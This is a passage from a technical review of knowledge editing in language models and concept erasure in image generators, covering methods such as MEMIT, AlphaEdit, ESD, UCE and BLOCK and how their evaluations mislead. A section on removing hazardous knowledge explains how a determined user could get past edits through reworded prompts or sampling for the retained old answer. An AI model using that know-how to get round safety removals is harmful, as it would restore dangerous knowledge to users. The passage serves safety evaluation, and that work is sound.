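Masked diffusion language models show that an edit at a good location can still fail. These models start with a row of masked slots and fill them in over several steps, in any order, and every position can use information from both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary models of similar size. In all four models, causal tracing pointed to the MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Editing also worked well there. Across layers, average edit success closely followed the tracing effect in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but much less closely in Dream (0.33).

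The models differed when the new answer had more than one token. The table gives the share of 200 edits at each length that produced the new answer, using MEMIT:

| Tokens in answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
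| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

Suppose the engineer wants the Space Needle to be in New York. MEMIT searches for a value that makes "New" and "York" likely while both slots are masked. But once the model has filled in "New", it has to predict "York" from a partly filled row, a case the search never included. Park and Jo tested this by taking edits that worked with every slot masked and revealing one correct token. In 33 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the answer, the model then got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong.

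Their correction adds randomly chosen, partly filled answers to the search. It edits the same layers and uses the same formula for the weight change, so the location was not the main problem. Testing on CounterFact would have hidden the failure, because about 98 per cent of its new answers are a single token in LLaDA's tokenizer.

### Reading a state and setting it

Small models of artificial worlds allow a stricter test, because researchers know the true state of the world and what should happen after any change to it. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers with about 25 million parameters to predict either moves in the board game Othello or the next frame in Rayworld, a world of two moving discs. Each Rayworld frame the model receives is only a single row of pixels.

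They compared two ways of changing the state inside a model, such as the colour of one Othello piece. Probe steering moves the activation along a probe's direction. An inverse map is a small network that does the reverse of a probe, producing an activation from a state. The researcher gives it the desired state and replaces the model's activation at one layer with its output. In the table, a probe score of 1 means the probe reads the state perfectly. Edit scores run from −1, where the prediction still matches the old state, to +1, where it matches the new one.

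| World | Linear probe | Steering along the probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, pieces never flip | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, disc positions | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The third row is the clearest case of a property that researchers can read but not control. If pieces never flip, a given square always ends up the same colour, so the model can predict legal moves without representing colour separately from position. A probe can read the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but neither method can change them.

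In standard Othello, where you edit matters. The model seems to compress the game so far into a board halfway through the network, and both methods work best there. Two layers later they fail, because the model is already computing the legal moves. The Rayworld model has no such stage. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that it gradually builds a picture of the next frame without ever representing the discs' positions in two dimensions. The inverse map writes an approximation of that picture, so it controls the model without revealing a stored position.

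Their explanation is that a model has to keep only the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best predictions. If that summary leaves out a variable, there may be nothing separate to edit. To test this, they took a Rayworld model with a coarser, eight-pixel view and changed its training so that it had to summarise the scene before it was given the next frame's viewpoint. The score for steering along the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the model could look back at earlier frames after it was given the viewpoint. These edits affect only one prediction. An inverse map also needs examples of the true state, which nobody has for a concept such as honesty in a language model.

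### Which kinds of localisation have helped?

Localisation has helped most when it identified a step that the model's answer depends on, such as looking up a fact or representing the board in Othello. Deleting located concept vectors has also worked. Tracing the output has helped to choose which token position to edit, but not which layer to edit for each fact. For skills, choosing circuits found before training has worked no better than choosing at random. An engineer who only wants a new answer can try several layers and keep the best. If she needs the old knowledge gone, finding the lookup layers is worthwhile, but she should still test whether retraining brings the knowledge back before she relies on the result.

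## Do edited models know the new fact, and does the rest of the model survive?

The usual test of model edits is poor at telling good edits from bad ones, so an engineer who tries several layers can't rely on it to pick the best edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7B had answered wrongly, edited the model to correct each answer, and asked the questions again as an ordinary question-answering test would. Averaged over six editing methods, the edited model answered 38.5 per cent of them correctly. On the same questions, the same methods scored 96.8 per cent on the usual test, close to what earlier papers had reported.

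### A test that supplies the answer

The usual test relies on teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. Suppose the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", the right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and each word is one token. The edited model first predicts "Beyoncé". The tester replaces this with "BC", and the model correctly predicts "Jean". It then predicts "is", which the tester replaces with "and", and the model gets "Toby" and "Gad" right. The test stops after five words, the length of the right answer, and the model scores three out of five. Without these corrections, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

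Teacher forcing therefore leaks both the words of the answer and its length. Yang and colleagues separated these effects on Llama-3-8B, using prompts that begin with a short task instruction. Each column in the table changes one thing from the column before it:

| Method | Answer's words supplied | Model's own words, cut to the right length | Scored by a judge model instead of word by word | Model decides when to stop |
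|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 94% | 80% | 75% | 53% |
| ROME | 93% | 85% | 78% | 56% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 79% | 70% | 53% |
| WISE (side memory) | 84% | 59% | 48% | 11% |
| GRACE (codebook) | 41% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

For every method except GRACE, letting the model decide when to stop lowered scores more than no longer giving it the answer's words. Some of the failed answers still contained the right fact. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but repeated it over and over. Another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", which is false. The 38.5 per cent is a fair estimate of how often a user gets a usable answer, but it probably understates how often the model learned the new fact.

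Harder questions don't explain the drop. The more realistic test lowered average success from about 96 per cent to 56 per cent on CounterFact and 44 per cent on ZsRE.

### A new answer or a new fact?

A model can also give the right new answer without treating it as true. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues edited models to say, for example, that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. They then asked the models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models and four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the results were:

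| Dataset | Gives the new answer after "is" | Gives the new answer after "is not" | Judges the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

The other eight methods behaved similarly. On the first three datasets, the edited Llama model completed between 52 and 89 per cent of the "is not" prompts with the new answer, depending on the method. On the fourth, Wiki-Counterfact, the rate was only 4 to 8 per cent, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result for that dataset when they say that all nine methods collapse on all four.

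They also ran the experiment in reverse, editing the model with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asking what her mother tongue is. With MEMIT, the model still gave the edited word for 81.5 per cent of the CounterFact prompts.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of the shortcut they suspected. The search for an edit rewards the model for outputting "English" after one prompt and doesn't penalise it for outputting "English" where that would be false. The way these methods work supports this explanation. The key for a name can't depend on the words after it, so the edited layer adds the same vector whether "is" or "is not" follows, and only later layers can take the "not" into account.

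However, Liu and colleagues don't report how often an unedited model would complete the negation test's "is not" prompts with the same word. Some of the 69.4 per cent may have nothing to do with the edit, because "is not English but French" is a natural way to continue the sentence.

The true-or-false test is better evidence. The model must label a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so the score mostly measures how often an edit turned a "False" into a "True". MEMIT scored 33 to 65 per cent on Llama and 14 to 49 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. In nearly all combinations of method, model and dataset, the score was lower than the rate at which the model produced the new answer itself.

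Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can drop the new answer during those steps. Ren and colleagues edited one to output Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is the son of Oedipus. Its reasoning began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", and ended with Clovis I. The edit had changed the first word, but the rest of the model's knowledge about kings then overrode it.

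### What happens to related facts?

Ren and colleagues applied all the ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B one after another, then tested portability, or whether the model's answers correctly reflect the consequences of an edited fact. The model generated free-form answers, and a second model judged whether they matched the reference answers in meaning.

| | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
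|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave existing keys unchanged, was the best of the methods that change the model's weights. It more than doubled the unedited model's portability score, but the edited model still missed over nine in ten of the new fact's consequences. Retrieval, which puts the new fact into the prompt, did better than every editing method on all four measures.

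Retrieval also did much better than editing on events, such as a company's founding, that each change several facts at once. Ren and colleagues split each event into separate facts for the editing methods and gave retrieval the original text. After a series of edits with AlphaEdit, the model answered 14 per cent of the questions about the events correctly, compared with 7 per cent for the unedited model and 53 per cent for retrieval. The edits also reduced the model's score on unrelated questions from 57 to 20 per cent.

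### Damage from a series of edits

Facts change all the time, so an engineer would normally make edits one by one over months. Most methods that change the weights can't withstand this. Ren and colleagues measured edit success on Llama-3.1-8B as the number of edits grew:

| Edits made | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
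| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% |

MEMIT worked about as well after 500 edits as after ten but had failed completely by 1,000, so a check at 500 would have shown almost no sign of the coming failure.

The loss extends beyond the edited facts. Ren and colleagues tested the reasoning model on five sets of mathematics problems, on which it averaged 53.5 per cent before editing. After ten ROME edits it averaged 50.7 per cent, and after 100 it solved none of the problems. With AlphaEdit, it still averaged 53.1 per cent after 100 edits.

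AlphaEdit's success over a long series of edits depends on the model and the settings. Ren and colleagues found that it was close to zero on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at every setting they tried. On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the strength of one penalty from 10 to 1 reduced success from 67 to 37 per cent.

Yang and colleagues found the same collapse in their own test of 1,000 edits on each of three models. The six methods averaged 9.3 per cent success. FT-M, the fine-tuning method, averaged 40.5 per cent, and the other five averaged about 3 per cent. But FT-M also heavily damaged the models' unrelated answers, with locality between 0.4 and 20 per cent. They suggest that FT-M lasts longer because it computes each update from the current weights, whereas the other methods rely on statistics or a helper network derived from the original model.

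### Did unrelated answers change?

The locality test compares a model's answers with a reference answer, so even the unedited model scores only 14.3 per cent. Editing with AlphaEdit reduced this to 8.4 per cent, a loss of about four tenths of the original score. The reasoning model lost about half of its score.

In a supplementary check, Ren and colleagues compared the edited model's answers with the original model's. After one AlphaEdit edit, 21 per cent of the answers to unrelated questions were identical, and after the whole series only 1.3 per cent were. Retrieval kept 46 per cent identical and GRACE kept all of them. The check shows how much a series of edits changes behaviour that it was supposed to leave alone. Different wording isn't always damage, though, since a model that answers "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" has lost no knowledge.

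Standard locality scores can miss such changes. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in one batch. The standard score, which uses teacher forcing, rose from 38.6 per cent before editing to 43.3 per cent with MEMIT and 45.3 per cent with AlphaEdit. Yet the model's most likely next token on unrelated questions stayed the same only 46 per cent of the time with MEMIT and 33 per cent with AlphaEdit.

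They also varied how strongly MEMIT protects existing knowledge, by a factor of 10,000. As the protection weakened, the standard score moved by about four points, while agreement on the most likely token fell from 83 to 29 per cent. When they ranked ten editing methods on two datasets, the standard scores gave nearly unrelated rankings (average correlation 0.10), but the new measures gave similar ones (0.82).

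The new measures can exaggerate the damage because they compare only the first token of each reply. ZsRE edits teach short answers, so an edited model may begin with a name where the original began with "The". That would count as a change even if the model could still give the fact. The shift to short answers could also explain why the standard score went up. Agreement of 33 per cent therefore doesn't mean the model has lost two thirds of its knowledge. An engineer would need both the first-token comparison and a check of whether complete answers still mean the same thing.

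### Why might small edits do so much damage?

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They run many texts through the model and find a set of perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary, ordered from the most variation to the least. Let sₖ be the typical size of the activations along direction k, measured from their average, and let cₖ be the change that an edit causes along it. The relative change is

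Rₖ = |cₖ| / sₖ

Suppose the activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another. An edit that shifts them by 0.1 along each direction changes the first by 1 per cent of its usual variation and the second by ten times its usual variation, which swamps any information the second direction carried. If 100 such edits push the same way, these relative changes become 100 times larger.

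The argument depends on three assumptions. Some directions must have a very low amplitude, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. A single edit must be small enough for a linear approximation to work. The directions must also stay roughly the same as edits accumulate.

The measurements partly support these assumptions. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction has about four million times the amplitude of the weakest. But "collapse" is a strong word for this layer, because its activations still effectively occupy about 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions. The weakest directions also drift quickly during a series of edits, which violates the last assumption. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts. They call their account a falsifiable hypothesis and don't claim that weak directions carry anything important.

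The paper's own data give reason to doubt that R explains the collapse. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, a single AlphaEdit edit pushed R above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions, while a single MEND edit pushed it above 1 in only one. Yet MEND failed within ten edits, and AlphaEdit lasted for more than 1,000. MEND may instead fail because its hypernetwork no longer matches the model after earlier edits have changed it.

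Edit success was lower when R was larger for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not significant. R also rises with the number of edits, so anything else that gets worse with each edit would correlate with it too. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to make edits that cause the same total change but avoid the weak directions, then check whether the model still works.

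### Edits that last longer

Ren and colleagues conclude that changing a model's weights causes the damage, largely regardless of the method. Three papers from the second half of 2026 suggest instead that much of the damage comes from how the changes are computed.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that MEMIT survives thousands of edits when it makes them all in one batch, but fails when it makes them one at a time. In a series, each edit adds its own weight change on top of the earlier ones. A batch instead finds one compromise for all the facts, and MEMIT's formula for it can be shortened to

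Δ = B A⁻¹

Here A is the sum of kkᵀ over the protected and edited keys k, with weights that balance the two groups. B is the sum of rkᵀ over the edits, weighted as in A, where each residual r is measured from the original model's value. To add another fact, the engineer adds one term to each sum and recalculates Δ. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same model weights as a batch edit of all the facts so far, and she doesn't have to store the old ones.

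Both sums grow with every edit, so their ratio can stay about the same size. Liu and colleagues prove that the total weight change then stays below a constant. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the upper bound instead grows in proportion to the number of edits, and for methods like AlphaEdit that protect earlier edits, it grows with the logarithm of that number. The proofs assume that keys and residuals stay within fixed limits. They may exceed those limits in a model that is already breaking down, so the bounds don't rule out the sudden failures seen in practice.

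On Qwen3-8B, 91.3 per cent of edits still succeeded after the method had made 10,000 single CounterFact edits. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5 per cent after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5 per cent after all 10,000. However, the model gave the new answer to only 49 per cent of reworded prompts. Locality was 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits and 8.8 per cent after 10,000. Without the unedited model's locality score for comparison, these low scores could reflect severe damage or just a poor match with the reference answers. The exact equivalence holds when the method edits one layer, or several layers with independent targets. MEMIT's usual edits across several layers can deviate from it, and rounding errors can also cause deviations.

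Edits also last longer when fine-tuning is better controlled. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer even when it is already high, and doesn't control what happens to the other words. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) stops raising the probability at a threshold, usually 85 per cent, and penalises changes in the other words' probabilities relative to each other. Suppose a model gives "French" 80 per cent, "Italian" 10, "German" 5 and "English" 5. If an edit raises "English" to 85 per cent and preserves the proportions among the others, "French" falls to about 12.6 per cent, "Italian" to 1.6 and "German" to 0.8.

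After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, KLOD had an edit success of 99.7 per cent and a locality of 44.8, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100. LocFT-BF, an earlier tuned method, had the same edit success but a locality of only 1.9. KLOD generalised less well, at 47 per cent compared with 56 for LocFT-BF. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD improved on LocFT-BF in both generalisation, at 68 per cent, and locality, at 29. Even with KLOD, both models lost more than half of their locality score. The main scores use teacher forcing, which probably inflates the success rate.

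Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate what an edit writes from the decision about when it should apply. They leave the original matrix W alone and add a gated vector for each fact:

output = Wh + g₁(h)u₁ + g₂(h)u₂ + …

The vector uᵢ encodes new fact i. The gate gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and opens when the activation h resembles those produced by prompts that should trigger the edit. Li and colleagues train the gates on rewordings of each request and on prompts about other facts concerning the same subject, such as a person's employer when the edit concerns their birthplace.

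With 839 to 1,301 edits on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, edit success was 95.5 to 99.9 per cent, and locality, measured against the unedited model's answers, was 98.1 to 100 per cent. Generalisation was only 22 to 47 per cent because the gates rarely open for new wordings. In a sample of 256 facts, the average gate value was 0.86 for the original request and 0.06 for a reworded one.

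ALOE and KLOD both fit all their edits at once, so neither result shows that a model still works after a thousand separate updates. The batch-equivalent method does show this, within its limits. The new methods make a good case that collapse is avoidable, but they don't show that the edited model can reason from the new fact, because none of the three papers includes portability among its main measures. ALOE and KLOD also weren't compared with retrieved text, the approach that did best in Ren and colleagues' tests.

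### What this means for removing hazardous knowledge

None of these studies tried to remove hazardous knowledge, but their results suggest that editing individual facts is a poor way to do it. Removal fails if even one determined user gets the old answer, whereas an update only needs to give most users the new one. The best edits here hold for about 90 per cent of rewordings. If failures were independent, someone who tried five wordings would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting past such an edit. At ALOE's best rate of 47 per cent, the chance would be 98 per cent. Getting past the edit makes a correct dangerous answer possible but doesn't guarantee one.

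The newer methods protect the rest of the model partly by leaving the old knowledge in place. ALOE doesn't change the original matrix, so a layer whose gate stays closed computes what it did before the edit. KLOD is designed to keep the probabilities of the other words in the same proportions, and in the example above "French" remains the second most likely answer. Keeping the old answer is harmless when the edit corrects a birthplace. But if the edit is meant to remove a step in making a weapon, an attacker could sample many replies and look for the second most likely answer.

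Dangerous knowledge is also rarely a single fact. Making a pathogen more transmissible involves many connected facts and skills, and the portability results suggest that editing one fact leaves most of its implications unchanged. An engineer could try to edit every related fact, but that would take thousands of edits, and most methods destroy the model at that scale.

When an edit is meant to remove knowledge, a collapsed model can look like a success. After 100 ROME edits, the reasoning model solved no mathematics problems, and it would presumably have failed a test of dangerous biology too. A test of removal therefore has to include ordinary questions from neighbouring subjects and compare the scores with the unedited model's. It should also include free-form writing, and it should test the removed knowledge in new wordings, as true-or-false statements and as a step in a longer problem.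 The engineer should then repeat the questions on a briefly retrained copy to check whether the knowledge comes back.

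## How are concepts steered and removed in image generators?

The shop from the earlier examples also makes its catalogue pictures with an image generator. Its engineer wants the generator to follow her prompts closely and to stop imitating a painter who has complained. Many methods for both tasks start from the difference that a prompt makes to the network's estimate of the noise.

### Guidance

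At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in the picture x twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, combined the two estimates. In the form now common,

ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

A weight of w = 0 ignores the prompt, w = 1 gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and larger weights exaggerate the prompt's effect. (Ho and Salimans count from a different starting point, so their w is one lower.)

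Suppose the estimate for two pixels is (0.5, 0.2) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.2) with it. At w = 5, the sampler uses (1.0, 0.2). The second pixel stays the same because the prompt makes no difference there. This resembles activation steering, with w in place of α, but the sampler recalculates the difference at every step, so the direction fits the current picture. Sampling takes more time because the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. Developers prepare a network for guidance by leaving out the prompt in a random 10 or 20 per cent of training examples.

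Guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better but also makes them more alike. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each picture by p(c | x)^(w − 1), where w is the guidance strength and p(c | x) measures how clearly the picture shows what the prompt asks for. Suppose half of a generator's dog pictures are typical portraits that score 0.9, and the other half are unusual views that score 0.45. At w = 5, the portraits become 2⁴ = 16 times as likely as the unusual views and make up 94 per cent of the output. Trained networks follow this formula only approximately.

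Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on small pictures of ImageNet objects, raising w from 1 to 5. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the objects confidently, rose from 54 to 260. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of reference pictures and gets worse when variety is lost, rose from 1.8 to 26.2. FID was best at w = 1.1. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that variety also falls in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss matters most for things already rare in the training data.

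### Concept sliders

Guidance strengthens everything in the prompt together. To change one property gradually, such as a person's age, an engineer can use a concept slider. Rewording the prompt would probably work less well, given how badly generators did on object counts and positions. The slider is a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the attention weights that is trained while the original weights stay fixed. According to *FreeSliders* (2025), the network with the adapter is trained to match a combination of the original network's noise estimates for a neutral prompt such as "person", a positive one such as "old person" and a negative one such as "young person". After training, the engineer sets the strength of the effect by multiplying the adapter by a number.

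A user can also switch the adapter on partway through generation. Kong and colleagues associate the noisy early steps with abstract content and the later steps with detail, so switching it on late should change the face but keep the composition.

For visual properties that are hard to put into words, *Concept Sliders* (2023) trains an adapter on pairs of before and after pictures. During training, the network denoises the "before" pictures with the adapter subtracted and the "after" pictures with it added, so the adapter learns the difference between them. FreeSliders offers sliders without training and extends them to audio and video.

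### Training a model to avoid a concept

Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer produces a given object, style or person. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) does this by fine-tuning, with a method called ESD. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the network, with weights θ\*, and trains another copy, θ, to minimise a loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out as

‖ ε_θ(x, c) − ( ε_θ\*(x, ∅) − η [ε_θ\*(x, c) − ε_θ\*(x, ∅)] ) ‖²

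The expression in round brackets is the guidance formula with a negative weight, −η. With the two-pixel numbers and η = 1, the trained copy should predict (0.4, 0.2) when the prompt names the painter. The method needs only the painter's name and takes 1,000 training steps to erase the painter's style.

Ordinary guidance then amplifies the edit, and including the painter's name in a prompt now pushes the picture away from the painter's style. If the estimate without a prompt is still (0.5, 0.2), guidance at w = 5 gives (0.0, 0.2), where the original network gave (1.0, 0.2).

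ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and is suited to erasing styles that users ask for by name. ESD-u trains the other layers and is suited to erasing concepts such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Training a model to erase a concept using only a single name tends to erase the name more thoroughly than the concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write varied descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church", and trains on random mixtures of their embeddings. It also uses reference pictures, but these risk erasing too much. For example, a network trained to avoid the shape of a gun may become worse at drawing cameras.

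### Rewriting the link between words and pictures

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, the queries come from regions of the picture, and the keys and values come from the prompt. One matrix turns each token's embedding into a key and another turns it into a value, so changing these matrices changes what a word contributes to the picture.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), or UCE, calculates the change directly. Let cᵢ be the embeddings to change, cᵢ\* their replacements (for instance "painting" in place of the painter's name), and cⱼ the embeddings to keep. Leaving out a small term that keeps the calculation stable, UCE chooses the matrix W that minimises

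Σ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ\*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

This is the same kind of least-squares problem that MEMIT solves for facts, with word embeddings as the keys. The approach also scales well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one method that combines such edits with adapters to remove up to 100 concepts, and another that makes more than 1,000 changes at once.

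Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that replacing every unwanted concept with the same neutral prompt does unnecessary damage to other concepts. Their method picks a separate replacement for each unwanted concept.

### Suppressing features

Run-time methods intervene during generation and leave the weights unchanged. Safe latent diffusion, for example, adds a second guidance term that pushes the picture away from unsafe content whenever the picture seems to be heading there. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a single direction for "unsafe" mixes many things, so guidance strong enough to remove the content also spoils the picture.

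Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features offer a finer target. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects the features that are more active on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. It then temporarily removes these features to see which harmless features change as a result, since those must share part of the unsafe direction. During generation, it subtracts only the part of the unsafe direction that is at right angles to those harmless features.

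In pictures generated from I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD and 5 after OrthoEraser. Applying OrthoEraser one layer before the chosen one left 17 detections, and applying it at layer 3 left 24, still 96 per cent fewer than with the original model.

Pictures from ordinary prompts hardly changed, with an FID of 1.15 relative to the original model's pictures. The formula subtracts nothing when no unsafe feature is active, so most ordinary pictures should come out the same and the low FID is unsurprising. Prompts for swimwear or classical sculpture would be a harder test.

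*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly et al., 2026) introduces BLOCK, a method that also works with features but builds the change into the weights. Many recent generators pass the encoded prompt through a narrow layer before it reaches the main network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. To remove a concept, the engineer finds the features that the concept's words activate and rewrites their directions so that together they produce the output of an empty prompt. Preparing the transcoder takes 10 to 100 minutes, and each removal then takes about a second or less.

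Kumar and colleagues measured success as the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the removed concept. For styles, the classifier often fails to recognise the style in the unedited model's pictures, too. Their accuracy figures for unedited models give the missing baseline in the second column:

| Style not recognised | Unedited | LOCOEDIT | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
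| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 41% | 62% | 70% |
| Flux | 68% | 66% | 67% | 89% |
| Infinity-2B | 61% | 81% | 69% | 87% |
| Infinity-8B | 37% | 80% | 77% | 85% |

UCE and LOCOEDIT, another closed-form method, did no better on Flux than leaving the model unedited. BLOCK clearly removed something, but less than its score of 89 per cent suggests. The classifier recognises objects much more reliably, and the results for objects are mixed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed 84 per cent of objects and BLOCK 68 per cent, but other objects remained recognisable in 93 per cent of BLOCK's pictures, compared with 82 per cent of UCE's.

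BLOCK has a clearer advantage when concepts are removed one at a time. The closed-form methods got sharply worse as Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten concepts this way, much as language models do under a series of edits. With BLOCK, ten separate removals change the same features as one joint removal, and its scores fell only gradually.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Related words have similar embeddings, so an edit to one affects the others, as it does with similar keys in ROME. UCE protects only the concepts it is given to keep, and protecting them can shift the edit's effects to other concepts, as in AlphaEdit.

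Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured this damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased one flower or dog breed at a time with ten methods and tested whether a classifier still recognised the others. In each cell below, the first number is the share of target pictures that were still recognisable, which should be low, and the second is the same share for the neighbours, which should be high:

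| Method | Alpine sea holly | Camellia | Chesapeake Bay retriever | Bluetick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 4 / 59% | 4 / 54% | 0 / 43% | 0 / 46% |
| ESD-x | 4 / 70% | 8 / 63% | 24 / 50% | 12 / 67% |
| UCE | 0 / 62% | 32 / 58% | 4 / 49% | 0 / 57% |
| RECE | 0 / 65% | 0 / 70% | 0 / 61% | 0 / 73% |
| GLoCE | 32 / 79% | 92 / 79% | 84 / 74% | 28 / 74% |
| NLCE | 0 / 82% | 12 / 84% | 16 / 79% | 0 / 76% |

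After MACE removed one breed, the model produced fewer than half as many recognisable pictures of other breeds. GLoCE, which erases only in the part of the picture where the target appears, preserved other breeds better, but partly because it often failed to erase the target.

Shi and colleagues' own method, NLCE, searches Wikipedia titles for concepts close to the target, removes the target's directions from the key and value matrices, and adds back the part needed for those neighbours. It then finds the regions of the picture where attention still goes to the target and sets the activations there to zero. NLCE preserved the most neighbours for all four targets but still lost about a fifth of them. RECE erased two of the targets more completely. The target scores are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 pictures per target, so small differences between methods mean little.

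### Where in the network and when?

Researchers have also tried to limit the damage by finding where a generator handles a concept. Earlier causal tracing had pointed to a single place, the first attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested edits at this location. A closed-form edit of the layer reduced the share of unsafe pictures on a test set from 24.8 to 7.1 per cent, and pushing the first block's output in random directions reduced it to 0.8 per cent. But both methods weakened the match between ordinary prompts and their pictures, measured by CLIP score, which fell from 0.310 to 0.273 with the closed-form edit and to 0.187 with the random push.

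Lee and colleagues explain that early layers contain partial features shared by many concepts, and that complete meanings form only in the last layers. Their method, HiRM, therefore changes only the first block's weights but chooses those changes by their effect on the last block's output. They report that this removes styles, objects and nudity with little harm to other images. Tracing identified useful weights to change, but the goal of the change was better defined at a later layer. Edits to masked diffusion language models also needed more than the correct location.

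Other methods target smaller or more numerous parts of the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that select single weights, neurons, whole transformer blocks or the generation steps at which a concept takes shape. The paper's own method, CeFlune, is based on a brain-scanning technique that compares a person doing a task with the same person at rest. It records how strongly each linear module responds during generation, with a prompt for the concept and with an empty prompt, and selects the modules whose responses differ. It then trains those modules to respond to the concept as the original model responds to an empty prompt.

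The method needs only linear modules, so it works on both older and newer designs. Li and colleagues report that it balances removing concepts and preserving image quality well compared with as many as 15 other methods. Good results alone don't show that the choice of modules mattered, because in language models, training randomly chosen components sometimes worked as well as training a located circuit. The natural control is to train the same number of random modules.

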